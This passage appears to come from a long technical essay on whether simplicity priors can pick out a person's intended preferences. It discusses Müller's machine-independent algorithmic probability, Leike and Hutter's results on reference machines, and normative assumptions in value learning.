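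If Conjecture 9 is true, the result could be much more stable, because the intended pair can be any number of bits more complex than the degenerate pairs. If the gap were more than 747 bits, switching between Tromp's two languages would not close it. For everyday languages, the figures that Bauwens and colleagues suggest would require a gap of 20,000 to 200,000 bits. With a gap that large, switching among those languages could not make the intended pair the simplest, though it could still change which degenerate pair was simplest.

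We can't infer the size of the margin from the number of human biases. A description of someone's behaviour already has to include how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay, and the intended pair may only need to add that this part of the behaviour is a mistake. Suppose a program for the policy is ten million bits long and has a separate part for each of 300 biases. Pointing to one place in the program takes about 24 bits, so pointing to all 300 takes about 7,200, which is far more than 747 but well short of 20,000. Marking the person's wants would add to the total, and a general rule for recognising biases would reduce it. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the margin for a real person.

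An estimate would need a definition of the intended pair, which Armstrong and Mindermann deliberately leave informal. A large collection of judgements about which of a person's choices were mistakes, in cases where most people agree, could substitute for one. Researchers would also need a compact program that predicts the person's behaviour, and then the shortest program they could find that turns the first program into a planner and a reward function matching those judgements. The length of this second program would limit how much more complex the intended pair could be than the simplest pair. A length of 300 bits would cast serious doubt on Conjecture 9, while 50,000 bits would make it more plausible, though a shorter program might still exist.

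Kokotajlo's hypothesis would be even harder to test. The descriptions of the intended pair and its closest rivals would be millions of bits long but differ in length by perhaps ten bits. Researchers would have to know those lengths almost exactly, and no search for short programs can guarantee that.

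## Ranking universal machines by how easily they emulate each other

Languages A and B disagree about whether the diner wants the dishes she orders, and both are reasonable in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. A measure of how natural each machine is might settle such disagreements. Neth argues that Solomonoff's method gives no reason to expect another zero after a run of zeros unless there is a principled reason to prefer a natural machine to a gruesome one. Müller looked for such a reason in the relations between machines, in *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible* (another version of *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*).

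### A random walk over machines

Müller's idea came from an imbalance between the ordinary machine U_nice and U_bad, the machine with the stored million-bit string. U_bad needs one bit to emulate U_nice, but U_nice needs about a million bits to emulate U_bad. Perhaps unnatural machines are hard to emulate in general. If so, we could let machines emulate one another at random and weight each machine by how often it comes up.

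To make this precise, Müller says that a computer C *emulates* a computer D via the string x if

C(xs) = D(s) for every string s.

Reading x turns C into D. His computers may accept any string as input, so their programs need not be prefix-free.

Emulation can proceed one bit at a time. A machine C becomes the machine C_0 after reading a 0 and C_1 after reading a 1. If C is universal, at least one of C_0 and C_1 is universal too, because C emulates some other universal machine E via a string of one or more bits. After reading the first bit of that string, C has become a machine that still emulates E, and through E it can emulate every other machine.

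The *emulation graph* has one point for each universal machine. An arrow leads from C to each of C_0 and C_1 that is universal. A random walk on the graph starts at some machine and follows the arrows, taking each with probability 1/2 when a machine has two.

On U_bad, a 0 leads to a machine that can only print the stored string. That machine isn't universal, so the walk always goes from U_bad to U_nice. Returning directly would require a particular sequence of about a million random bits.

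Müller wanted a *stationary distribution*, a set of weights μ(C) that add up to 1 and satisfy

μ(D) = Σ_C μ(C) p(C → D),

where p(C → D) is the probability of stepping from C to D. If we pick the starting machine according to these weights, the walk has the same distribution after one step, and therefore after any number of steps.

As a toy example of how the weights would work, suppose there are only two machines, "bad" and "nice". The walk always moves from "bad" to "nice", but moves from "nice" to "bad" only one time in a thousand and otherwise stays where it is. Stationarity requires μ(bad) = μ(nice)/1000, so the weights are 1/1001 for "bad" and 1000/1001 for "nice". Wherever the walk starts, in the long run it spends about 99.9% of its time at "nice".

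With such weights for all universal machines, nobody would have to choose one. The prior probability of an object x would be the average

P(x) = Σ_U μ(U) P_U(x),

where P_U(x) is the probability that U outputs x on random input. For a prefix-free machine, this is the simplicity weight 2^(−K_U(x)) up to a bounded factor. The negative logarithm of P(x) would then serve as a complexity that belongs to no machine in particular.

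Every universal machine can reach every other, and Müller shows that the walk does not settle into a fixed cycle of visits. The theory of random walks then implies that either every machine has a positive long-run share of the visits, with the shares adding up to 1 whatever the starting point, or every machine's share is zero, which is unfortunately the case here.

### How the walk escapes

The first proof constructs an endless chain of machines from which the walk may never return. It starts with a machine M_1, built from an ordinary universal machine U. M_1 splits its input into blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If it finds a block of all zeros, it passes everything after that block to U. If it finds no such block, it prints a 1 for every complete block it has read.

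Let M_2 be the machine that M_1 becomes after one block without a hit, M_3 the machine it becomes after two, and so on. M_i next reads a block of i bits. It is universal because i zeros turn it into U. The machines are all different, since M_i prints i − 1 ones if it gets no further input.

M_1 checks only whether a block is all zeros, so any block of i bits that contains a 1 turns M_i into M_(i+1). Both bits lead to a universal machine at every point, so the walk always takes each with probability 1/2. The probability of moving from M_i to M_(i+1) within i steps is therefore 1 − 2^(−i).

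| Machine | Length of next block | Probability of moving on | Probability of having moved on every time since M_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_1 | 1 | 1/2 | 50% |
| M_2 | 2 | 3/4 | 37.5% |
| M_3 | 3 | 7/8 | 32.8% |
| M_4 | 4 | 15/16 | 30.8% |
| M_10 | 10 | 1023/1024 | 28.9% |

The figures in the last column keep falling but never go below about 28.9%, the infinite product of all the factors 1 − 2^(−i). A walk that starts at M_1 therefore has at least this probability of following the chain forever. If it leaves the chain and returns to M_1, it again has at least this probability of never coming back, so an endless walk visits M_1 at most about three and a half times on average.

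A walk is *transient* if it may never return to its starting point. Since every universal machine can reach every other, a walk that is transient at M_1 is transient everywhere, and no stationary distribution exists. Müller compares M_1 to a computer virus because each machine in the chain mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself. He named the theorem the "Markoff Chaney Virus" after a character in the *Illuminatus!* novels.

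A related scheme has the same problem. Suppose we run a universal machine on random bits, run its output as the next program, and repeat. Some program prints a copy of itself with an extra string attached. That copy prints a longer copy, and so on, so the first program's probability keeps moving to longer strings and never settles.

This proof depends on machines that nobody would want to use. M_20 only counts blocks unless it reads twenty zeros in a row, which happens about one time in a million. Müller's other proof is more damaging because it does not depend on peculiar machines, which a slightly different walk might avoid.

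### Relabelling the outputs

Let σ be a *computable permutation* of strings, which is a computable rule that turns each string into a string so that every string comes from exactly one string. One example is flipping every bit, which turns 10111 into 01000 and 01000 back into 10111. For any machine C, let σC be the machine that runs C and then applies σ to the output.

This change leaves the relations of emulation as they were. If C becomes D after reading the bit b, then C(bs) = D(s) for every s, and therefore

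σ(C(bs)) = σ(D(s)) for every s.

If C becomes D after reading a bit, σC becomes σD after reading the same bit. If C is universal, σC is too. The emulation graph looks the same from σC as from C, with the same arrows and probabilities.

Now suppose that a stationary distribution existed. The theory says that there can be only one for this walk. Relabelling every machine would turn it into another stationary distribution for the same graph, so the two would have to be equal, and

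μ(C) = μ(σC).

This is Müller's Theorem IV.6. It applies to any set of machines that has a stationary distribution and contains, for each of its machines, the versions relabelled by σ and by σ⁻¹.

The set of all universal machines contains every relabelled version of each machine. There are infinitely many relabellings, because we can exchange the string 0 with 1, 00 or any other string and leave all other strings unchanged. Müller defines the weight of a string as the total weight of the machines that print it when they receive no input. By symmetry, every string must have the same weight. But infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1, because their sum is infinite if they are positive and zero if they are zero. Theorem IV.7 extends this result to any set of machines that is closed under enough relabellings to carry each string to infinitely many others.

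Müller interprets a relabelling as a change in the names of the objects that the strings describe. In his example, a physicist who wants to know the complexity of an arrangement of gas particles in a box can divide the possible positions and velocities into small ranges and assign each arrangement a binary string. There are many such codes, and they can give different complexities for the same arrangement. Changing the code doesn't change the gas, so an account of complexity based on the machines alone gives no reason to prefer one code to another.

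Müller concludes that every attempt to get rid of the constant must fail because of this ambiguity. He proves this for his own random walk but only argues that it extends to all other methods, although he presents the general claim as the paper's main result. The argument is convincing against methods that treat a machine and its relabelled versions alike. The impossibility proof would not apply to a method that favoured some labels over others, but someone would have to choose those labels. No later reply seems to have removed this difficulty, and Neth was still asking for a principled choice of machine in 2022.

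### Smaller sets of machines

The walk can have a stationary distribution if we restrict it to certain machines. It always has one in what Müller calls a trivial case, where the set of machines is finite, all of them can emulate one another, and the walk is not periodic.

There are infinite examples too. Müller models them on a walk along the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on that is more likely to step left than right. Suppose it steps left two times out of three. In the long run, the walk must cross from n to n + 1 as often as it crosses back, so

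μ(n) × 1/3 = μ(n + 1) × 2/3.

Each number then has half the weight of the one before, so the total is finite. The drift to the left brings the walk back, which doesn't happen in the walk over all universal machines.

For such sets Müller obtains much of what he wanted. The weights don't depend on where the walk starts. They also give every string a weight, and under some further conditions this weight equals the average, over all machines in the set, of how often each machine outputs the string on random input. If k(C, D) is the length of the shortest string that turns C into D, the relative weights of any two machines in the set satisfy

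2^(−k(C, D)) ≤ μ(D)/μ(C) ≤ 2^(k(D, C)).

The bound is loose. If a suitable set contained both U_nice and U_bad, the bound would allow U_bad any weight from about 2^(−1,000,000) times that of U_nice up to twice that of U_nice. The bound alone therefore does not show that the unnatural machine gets the smaller weight.

Some harmless machines, such as the one that simply returns its input, can never belong to a set with a stationary distribution. After reading 01, that machine becomes one that puts 01 in front of whatever comes next. No further input can turn it back, so the walk cannot return to it.

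Müller's approach also requires choosing a set of machines. By Theorem IV.8, if a set Φ has a stationary distribution, so does the set σΦ that we get by relabelling the outputs of all its machines, and each machine keeps its weight after relabelling. So for every suitable set there are others that are just as good. Müller calls his approach only partially successful because choosing a set replaces the old ambiguity with a new one.

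### A preference model and its reverse

Müller does not discuss preferences, but his argument has a direct consequence for the sign-flipped pair. The following is a deduction from it.

We first check that the sign flip is a computable permutation. Suppose there are finitely many situations, actions and possible reward levels, and that the negative of every possible reward is also possible. A reward function is then a finite table of numbers, and a planner is a finite table listing the policy it returns for each reward function. So every planner-reward pair has a standard encoding as a string. To flip a pair, we negate every number in the reward table. In the planner's table, we swap the policy listed for each reward function with the policy listed for its negative, because −p(R) = p(−R). Strings that do not encode a pair stay as they are. Flipping twice restores the original string, so the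 flip is a permutation. Let σ now be this permutation.

Let m be the diner's intended pair and m′ its flip. A program makes the relabelled machine σU output m exactly when it makes U output m′. Therefore

P_U(m′) = P_(σU)(m).

Now take any weights μ on universal machines that respect the relabelling, so that μ(σU) = μ(U) for every U. The prior probability of the flip, averaged over machines, is

P(m′) = Σ_U μ(U) P_U(m′)

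= Σ_U μ(U) P_(σU)(m)

= Σ_U μ(σU) P_(σU)(m)

= Σ_V μ(V) P_V(m) = P(m).

The second line uses the fact about programs, and the third uses the equal weights of U and σU. In the last line, V stands for σU. As U runs through all universal machines, σU is each of them exactly once, so the sum is the same as the sum for m. The calculation also works with the simplicity weights 2^(−K_U(m)) in place of P_U(m).

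For example, languages A and B give odds of 256 to 1 in opposite directions, so an observer who weights the two languages equally ends up with even odds.

Watching the diner would not change these odds, and an assistant with no other accounts to consider would expect the same reward from serving fruit as from serving cake. If Müller's programme had succeeded in this form, it would have removed the dependence on the choice of machine, but the assistant would have been unable to tell whether to help the diner or thwart her.

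Müller's impossibility proof does not make this result vacuous, because although no weighting of the set of all universal machines respects *every* relabelling, many respect the sign flip. One can be built from any weights μ that add up to 1 by replacing the weight of each machine U with the average of μ(U) and μ(σU), where σU is the flipped version of U. The new weights still add up to 1, and each machine has the same weight as its flipped version. Müller's contradiction arises only when infinitely many machines or strings must share the same weight, and the sign flip requires at most two to share one.

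A machine and its flipped version have identical positions in the emulation graph, so a method that uses only the graph will give them the same weight. We could weight them differently, but only with some other reason to favour one of them, such as an assumption that people mostly pursue what they want.

The tie does not automatically extend to the other degenerate pairs. The account in which the diner wants nothing and acts by rote is its own flip, because negating zero gives zero and the planner p_π ignores its input. We therefore can't use the sign flip to tell whether this account is more probable than the intended pair.

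Another relabelling would also give the intended pair and the rote account equal rank. It swaps their encodings and leaves all other strings unchanged. A prior that had to respect every such relabelling would rank no model above any other, so it could not implement Occam's razor. Anyone who wants to use simplicity at all has to reject some relabellings as artificial.

The sign flip is harder to reject than most. The exchange just described needs a full description of at least one of the two accounts, which for a real person may take millions of bits. The sign flip needs only the instruction to negate both halves of a pair, which is the same for everybody. By Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 8, the complexities of a pair and its flip already differ by at most c bits on a reasonable language, and averaging over machines in this way would reduce the difference to zero.

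### Attempts to repair the walk

Researchers discussed Müller's paper at a workshop on logical uncertainty held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), because prior probabilities for statements of logic raise a similar problem. One participant objected that Müller's walk penalises machines that are hard for others to emulate, but not machines that are bad at emulating others. This is why the chain M_1, M_2, M_3 and so on causes trouble. The further along the chain a machine is, the worse it is at emulating anything except its own successors, yet the walk is ever more likely to stay there. Some natural changes to the transition probabilities make this particular chain harmless.

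Two other participants, named in the discussion only as Jacob and Janos, then proved that such changes would not be enough. Their note keeps Müller's graph, restricted to prefix-free universal machines, but allows any transition probabilities that are positive on every arrow and treat relabelled machines alike. No choice of probabilities within these rules gives a stationary distribution. The walk is not even *null recurrent*, which would mean that it is certain to return to every machine but takes infinitely long on average, so it eventually leaves every machine for good.

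In a comment on the note, Jonathan Lee gives a shorter proof of just the claim that no stationary distribution exists. If one existed, it would be unique. Relabelling preserves all the transition probabilities, so relabelling would also have to preserve that distribution. Every machine would then have the same weight as its infinitely many relabelled versions, and that weight could only be zero. This is essentially Müller's second argument, but it no longer depends on his choice of probabilities. Lee adds that any group of relabellings is enough if it gives every machine infinitely many versions.

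Lee takes this to show that the symmetry condition is too strong. He thinks we shouldn't expect the world to look the same if we start from a "wrong" machine, meaning a complicated one. Müller's conclusion depends on this point. If a relabelling takes a million bits to describe, it seems odd to require that a machine with it built in count as much as the machine without it.

It is easy to obtain a stationary distribution once the symmetry is gone. Lee suggests adding a jump, with probability 1/2, from every machine to one chosen machine U. The walk then keeps returning to U, so it can't escape. The time since the last jump is n steps with probability 2^(−(n+1)), and the weight of a machine is

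μ(M) = Σ_n 2^(−(n+1)) × (probability that U has become M after n random bits).

If only one string turns U into M, and each of its n bits has probability 1/2, the weight of M is 2^(−(2n+1)). Each extra bit in this interpreter string divides the weight by four. The weights resemble a simplicity prior over machines, as Lee intended, but they measure simplicity relative to U. An observer who starts from a machine that favours the diner's flipped pair can therefore end up with an average that also favours that pair.

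Lee's more ambitious proposal is to keep a weaker form of the symmetry. The probability of moving from C to D would no longer have to equal the probability of moving between their versions under each relabelling Γ. It would only have to equal the average over relabellings:

p(C → D) = Σ_Γ μ(Γ) p(Γ(C) → Γ(D)),

where μ(Γ) is now the weight of the relabelling. The weights would determine the transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities would in turn determine the weights, so one would look for a combination that reproduces itself. Lee considers it plausible that there is a canonical way to do the second half of this, but he does not know how to formalise it.

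This would probably not help much in the diner's case. If the weights favoured simple relabellings, the sign flip would get some of the most weight, while swapping the intended pair with the rote account would get almost none. Such a prior might rank the intended pair well above or well below the rote account, yet still rank the intended pair and its flip almost equally. Nobody has constructed such a prior, so this is only a guess.

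Other comments on the note explore weights that add up to infinity. These can't serve as probabilities, but the ratio between two machines' weights could still indicate which is simpler. One such measure addresses the workshop objection by counting both the bits M needs to emulate another machine M* and the bits M* needs to emulate M. If these add up to n bits, M* contributes 2^-n to M's score, which is the sum of these contributions over all machines M*. Every machine gets a finite score, but the commenter who proposed the measure found that a machine can score close to the maximum by easily emulating many variations of itself, each of which needs at most two bits to emulate the original. Machines that aren't especially good at running other machines' programs can therefore get high scores.

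The same commenter also tried removing the outputs, so that a machine can only halt or run forever and relabelling has no effect. But if machines whose emulation graphs agree for many steps must have similar weights, any machine with a positive weight has infinitely many neighbours with at least half that weight, and the total is again infinite. The commenter thought this requirement was questionable, because a complicated change to a simple machine should reduce its weight even if it leaves the early steps unaffected, and considered the question open. Even a positive answer wouldn't be enough for preference inference, because a machine without outputs can't print a planner-reward pair. Someone would have to add the outputs afterwards and decide which string stands for the diner's intended pair and which for its flip.

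## Choosing the machine with the shortest interpreters

Müller wanted to weigh all universal machines at once, so that nobody would have to choose one. Hutter had suggested the more modest approach of fixing one reference machine U and accepting another machine V only if a short interpreter lets U run V's programs. Leike and Hutter consider adding the reverse requirement, that V should need only a short interpreter to run U's programs.

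### A limit in each direction

The two requirements limit different biases. Let a again be the length of the shortest interpreter that lets U run V's programs, and b the length of the shortest one that lets V run U's. If a is small, no object is much simpler on V than on U, because K_V(x) ≥ K_U(x) − a. Müller's machine with the stored million-bit string fails this requirement, since U's interpreter for it has to contain the string. If b is small, no object is much more complex on V than on U, because K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + b. This excludes a machine that favours one account of the diner by requiring a thousand extra digits in front of every other program.

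Leike and Hutter object that the test just moves the choice to the reference machine. The sign flip shows how completely it does so. Let σU be the machine that runs U and then negates both halves of any planner-reward pair in the output. Suppose the string i lets U run σU's programs, so that U(iq) = σU(q) for every program q. Flipping both sides gives

σU(iq) = U(q).

The same string therefore lets σU run U's programs, so neither machine is easier to imitate. If i is short enough to pass the test, both machines pass, although the diner's intended account may be simpler on one and its flip simpler on the other. If i is too long, only the machine chosen as the reference passes.

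The threshold is also hard to set. If the test allows interpreters of up to t bits in each direction, switching from the reference machine to an accepted one can change one account's lead over another by up to 2t bits. An eight-bit lead is therefore guaranteed to survive only if t is at most three. Tromp needed 130 bits to run combinatory logic in the lambda calculus, so a three-bit limit would probably exclude everything except trivial variants of the reference machine.

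The test can also reject harmless machines. Bauwens and colleagues distinguish universality in Solomonoff's sense from optimality in Kolmogorov's sense. A machine is universal if it can run any other machine's programs once a fixed string is put in front of them. It is optimal if complexities on it exceed those on any other machine by at most a constant. Every universal machine is optimal, but not vice versa. For example, a computer might accept only programs with an even number of bits. We can run any of U's programs on it by putting 1 in front if the program's length is odd and 00 if it is even. Every complexity is then one or two bits higher than on U, so no lead changes by more than one bit. But no single string works in front of every program, so the computer has no interpreter to measure.

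### How few bits a harmful machine needs

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives interpreter lengths for three machines that make AIXI, or a computable variant of it, misbehave. In the table, K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself, and all entries are upper bounds.

| Prior | Extra bits for U to run the harmful machine | Extra bits for the harmful machine to run U |
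|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + a constant | 0 |

The indifference prior makes all actions look equally good to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The prior's machine reads m random bits before the program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions, reversing the choice at each step where the bit is 1. Averaged over all possible scramblings, every action has the same expected result. The test works reasonably well against this machine, because the second interpreter may take a million bits if the agent plans a million steps ahead, though it takes only a hundred bits for a hundred steps.

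The dogmatic prior, under which the agent believes that any departure from a policy π leads to permanent zero reward, needs much shorter interpreters. Suppose π is "always take the first action" and ε is 1/128. Both have very short descriptions, and the harmful machine needs only seven bits to run U's programs. In the other direction, the main known part of the interpreter's length is K(U), which is at most 210 bits for Tromp's lambda calculus. This comparison is rough, because Leike does not give the size of the constant and his machines take actions as input as well as programs. Still, a threshold that accepts both of Tromp's innocent languages may have to allow 617 bits, so it might well accept a dogmatic machine too.

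The test would penalize a complicated dogma more, because K(π) would be larger. It therefore limits how much information a designer can hide in a machine, but a harmful bias may contain very little information. For example, the diner's flipped account reverses everything she wants with just two minus signs.

Leike uses the Gödel prior against AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that follows a program only after proving that the program never overestimates its own future reward. At each step, the harmful machine searches a little further for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. If it found one, it would replace the program's estimate with a number above the highest possible reward. Assuming that the axioms are consistent, it never finds one, so it gives the same output as U for every program. But a proof that a program never overestimates its reward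 would now imply that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. AIXItl therefore approves no programs and has no policy to follow.

Comparing interpreter lengths cannot distinguish two machines that give the same output for every program. This does not affect preference inference, because every planner-reward pair has the same complexity on both machines. It is a problem only for an agent that has to prove things about its own machine.

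Judging machines by results instead would still require choosing a machine, because the test needs one to weight the environments. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same prior as the test. However, Leike and Hutter prove that for any such test, a version of AIXI built on another universal prior scores as close as we like to the lowest possible. They also prove that every computable policy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some version of the test.

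### Minimal languages

One way to stop the regress is to choose the smallest universal language available as the reference. A language with two or three basic operations has little room for a stored answer, and the people who designed the existing ones weren't thinking about anybody's preferences.

| Formalism | What it makes primitive | What this offers for planners and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Binary lambda calculus | introducing a variable, referring back to it, applying a function | applying a planner to a reward function takes two bits |
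| Combinatory logic | the functions S and K, and application | applying a planner to a reward function takes one bit |
| Turing machine with few states and symbols | reading and writing a symbol, moving one square, changing state | nothing directly |

In the first two languages, a very short program can turn a planner-reward pair into a policy. This helps keep the degenerate pairs nearly as simple as the intended one, but it doesn't favour any pair over its flip. None of the three formalisms has a built-in notion of one quantity being greater than another, or of wanting something.

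We can see how even-handed the lambda calculus is by writing the step in which a planner chooses between two actions, x and y. Let L be a program that compares their rewards, and let L x y be "true", which selects the first of the next two items, if x has the lower reward, and "false" otherwise. The two planners then take these steps:

- greedy: L x y y x;
- anti-greedy: L x y x y.

Both steps contain the same symbols, with the last two exchanged. In Tromp's code, introducing the two variables takes four bits and the four applications take eight. Each step uses x twice, at three bits per use, and y twice, at two bits per use. Each step therefore takes 22 bits plus the length of L.

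Rewards can be equally symmetrical. The lambda calculus has no negative numbers, but a programmer can represent a signed number as two counts, one to add and one to subtract. Then 1 and −1 consist of the same two counts in opposite order and have programs of the same length. The intended account of the diner and its flip therefore tie, though some trick might shorten the program for one of them by a few bits. In that case, which account is simpler depends on a quirk of the language.

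Leike and Hutter notice the same symmetry in agents. Replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it, so scoring extremely badly on the intelligence test is just as hard as scoring extremely well. Minimality therefore gives no reason to favour maximising, as with the choice between the toy languages A and B.

Somebody also has to decide what the output of a minimal machine means. Neth mentions in a note that predictions depend on how we encode a real problem as a string of bits, but he sets the difficulty aside. For the diner, someone must decide which of the two counts is added. Reversing this convention reverses every want without changing the machine.

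Small Turing machines may also fall outside the invariance theorem, even if they can compute anything. The computer whose programs need every digit written twice is one such machine. Bédard gives a more extreme example, a machine on which another machine's program, read as a number q, must be written as q ones, so a 20-bit program can grow to about a million bits. Choosing a reference machine therefore requires checking how it encodes other machines' programs, as well as how short its table of states is.

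Recent work has not supplied a better criterion. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that universal machines are not unique and then assumes a canonical one. Bauwens and colleagues survey how authors handle the choice and report that those who leave it open usually do so because most inequalities in the theory hold only up to an additive constant.

### What all universal priors have in common

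If no machine stands out, we might accept many of them and rely on whatever their priors share. The usual definition suggests that they share two respectable principles. A machine's prior gives each output the probability that the machine produces it when fed fair coin tosses. Programs of equal length come up equally often, which resembles the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probabilities when nothing favours one of them. A shorter program comes up more often than a longer one, which resembles Occam's razor.

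*A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2017) shows that for every universal machine that receives bits from a biased coin, another produces exactly the same output probabilities from a fair coin, and vice versa. This holds even when the bias makes some longer programs more likely than shorter ones. If the coin comes up 1 nine times out of ten, the seven-bit program 1111111 has a probability of about 48%, while the one-bit program 0 has a probability of 10%.

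The theorem covers any computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. If the source never produces certain strings, the machine must not use them as interpreters. In the proof, a machine's prior is a weighted sum over all the machines it can imitate, where each weight is the probability that the source produces the interpreter for that machine. Changing the source changes the weights, but one can design a new universal machine whose interpreters have the right probabilities to restore the original sum. Sterkenburg also proves the result for prefix-free machines.

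He concludes that the theorem undermines the link between these priors and the two principles, insofar as that link depends on the fair coin. The construction yields the same full set of universal priors whether it starts from a source that favours short programs or one that often favours long ones.

Sterkenburg also shows that Hutter's optimality argument gives no reason to single out one universal prior. Hutter had argued that weights of 2^(−K) are optimal because any other permitted weights can exceed them by at most a constant factor. Sterkenburg calls this optimality meaningless, since every universal prior can be written as a sum with weights that have the same property.

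The full set also contains almost any odds between the diner's intended account and its flip. For example, one machine behaves like U after reading a 0. After a 1, it reads two more bits, prints the intended account for three of the four combinations and prints the flip for the fourth. This machine is universal, and if both accounts have long programs on U, its odds are about 3 to 1. Assigning the four combinations differently, or reading more bits, gives other odds. So someone who accepts all universal priors can't use them to decide which account to believe.

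### Neth's dilemma

Accepting many machines is easier to defend for prediction, because ideal predictors based on different machines eventually agree. Neth objects that this agreement can fail for the computable approximations people would actually use, such as those that stop searching for short programs after a fixed time.

The argument relies on a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior, we can define an infinite binary sequence that starts with 0 and continues with whichever digit is less likely under the prior, or 0 in a tie. A program can compute this sequence because it can compute the prior. But the prior assigns each digit after the first a probability of at most 1/2, given the digits before it, so it assigns the whole sequence a probability of zero.

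Two approximations can assign probability zero to different outcomes. Neth gives the example of a prior that treats every digit as a fair coin toss and so assigns probability zero to an endless run of zeros. Another computable prior could assign that run probability one. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one prior assigns positive probability to something that another assigns zero, the first must also assign some probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

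Defenders of Solomonoff prediction must therefore either keep the uncomputable prior, which converges but nobody can use, or use an approximation and accept that the choice of machine may matter forever. They could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but this would build in an assumption about the world, because every computable prior rules out some computable sequence. Even with a convincing argument for one natural machine, they would still have to choose how to approximate its prior.

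For preference inference, neither option removes the dependence on the machine, since even under the uncomputable prior, the odds between compatible accounts stay at their initial values. Approximation can also make the ranking depend on how long the search runs. Suppose a search in language A first finds a 500-bit program for the flipped account. Adding two "negate" tokens gives a 508-bit program for the intended account. If the search stopped there, an assistant would favour the flip by 256 to 1, but a longer search might have found a 396-bit program for the intended account and reversed the ranking.

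### Whether many priors can guide one assistant

Subjective Bayesians hold that a prior expresses a person's assumptions, and that reasonable people can start from different ones. Neth quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who accepted that honest people might disagree even if they communicated freely and made no errors in reasoning. On this view, it is unsurprising when two priors fail to converge, because convergence requires some shared assumptions. Neth therefore aims his dilemma only at those who hope for a universal prior that assumes nothing substantial about the world.

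The reply is sound for prediction. Forecasters can start from different priors, bet on them and see who does better. If they agree on which events are possible, they can expect their forecasts to converge. Observers who use languages A and B already make the same forecasts about the diner, so they can't settle which dish to serve her by comparing predictions. Savage's view allows both observers to keep their priors, but it gives the diner no way to decide which observer should choose her dessert.

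A designer could instead have the assistant consult several priors and act only when the same action is best under all of them. This would work for large differences in complexity, such as the one between the intended account and the rival with 10,000 random rewards. But if the intended account is thousands of bits more complex than the degenerate ones, as Armstrong and Mindermann believe, all the priors could favor a wrong account. And the priors may rank two accounts differently when the difference in complexity is small, as it is between the intended account and its flip.

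Another possible rule is to choose the action with the best worst case. Suppose the designer admits A and B and considers only the intended account and its flip, with odds of 256 to 1 in opposite directions. On the intended account, cake is worth 0 and fruit is worth 1. We can subtract 1 from both rewards without changing what the diner wants, but this changes the rule's recommendation:

| Intended rewards for cake / fruit | Lowest expected reward for cake | Lowest expected reward for fruit | Choice |
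|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 0 | −0.99 | cake |
| −1 / 0 | −0.99 | 0 | fruit |

The recommendation depends on where the designer set the scale's zero point. Comparing regrets would remove this dependence but produce a tie, because serving the wrong dish causes the same regret under either prior.

It is also unclear whose opinion these priors express. Savage defended disagreement between people who hold the beliefs in question. The odds of 256 to 1 in language A depend on how many bits each token takes, and a subjective Bayesian would want to know whether the designer believes them.

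## Choosing the language on purpose, as an assumption about people

A designer can start from beliefs about people and choose a language that expresses them. Looking for a neutral language instead can produce odds that nobody believes. Armstrong gave a reason for choosing the language this way in his reply to Kokotajlo. People have a *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. He wrote that this ability makes it simple to split someone's behaviour into wants and biases, a task that is complex without it. Nobody can easily switch the ability off, so the split always feels simple, even though it is very hard to write as code. If he is right, the intended account is longer in an everyday programming language because it has to spell out knowledge that every human observer already has.

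### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumption* for an assumption about the planner or the reward function that no observation can establish, but that helps pick out a good account. Examples are "people mostly pursue what they want" and "paying more for chocolate after seeing a large irrelevant number is a mistake." They compare the need for such assumptions to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without adding a premise.

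They also argue that people already share some such assumptions. Human observers face the same ambiguity between compatible pairs as machines do, yet they routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. Neither behaviour nor simplicity can explain this agreement, so people must have other assumptions in common. The argument does not show that these assumptions are correct. The agreement may also be narrower than it looks. A commenter on Armstrong's essay thought that people read each other's intentions well mainly because they deal with others who resemble them.

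A language can express such an assumption precisely, because each extra bit of program length halves the prior weight. Suppose a designer thinks people are a million times more likely to pursue their goals than to pursue the opposite. A million is about 2^20, so the sign-flipped account should be 20 bits longer than the intended one. In the toy language A, the flip needs two four-bit "negate" tokens, which give odds of only 256 to 1. The designer could bring the flip to 20 bits by adding a separate 16-bit token for negating a planner. The difference in length would then reflect a belief the designer can defend instead of the size of a token.

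### Background knowledge in the prior

The usual way to give a simplicity prior some background knowledge is *conditional complexity*. The machine receives a text y free of charge, and a program has to supply only what y leaves out:

K_U(x | y) = min { |q| : U(q, y) = x }.

Rathmanner and Hutter propose adding prior knowledge y to Solomonoff's predictor by measuring each hypothesis's complexity conditional on y. A program can always ignore y, so no hypothesis becomes more complex, and the true one may become much simpler. Their second method puts y in front of the data and lets the predictor continue the combined sequence. They consider the two methods nearly equivalent in theory, but recommend the first when y is a partial theory and the second when y consists of earlier observations.

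Supplying y amounts to changing the language. Let V be the machine that runs every program on U with y as an extra input. Then K_V(x) = K_U(x | y), and V is universal because its programs can ignore y. U can run V's programs using an interpreter that contains a description of y, and this interpreter is at most about K_U(y) bits long.

For two compatible pairs a and b, the odds of a against b are now

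2^(K_U(b | y) − K_U(a | y)).

Background knowledge that shortens both programs by a thousand bits therefore doesn't change which one is shorter. To favor the intended pair, it has to shorten that pair's program by more than it shortens the others.

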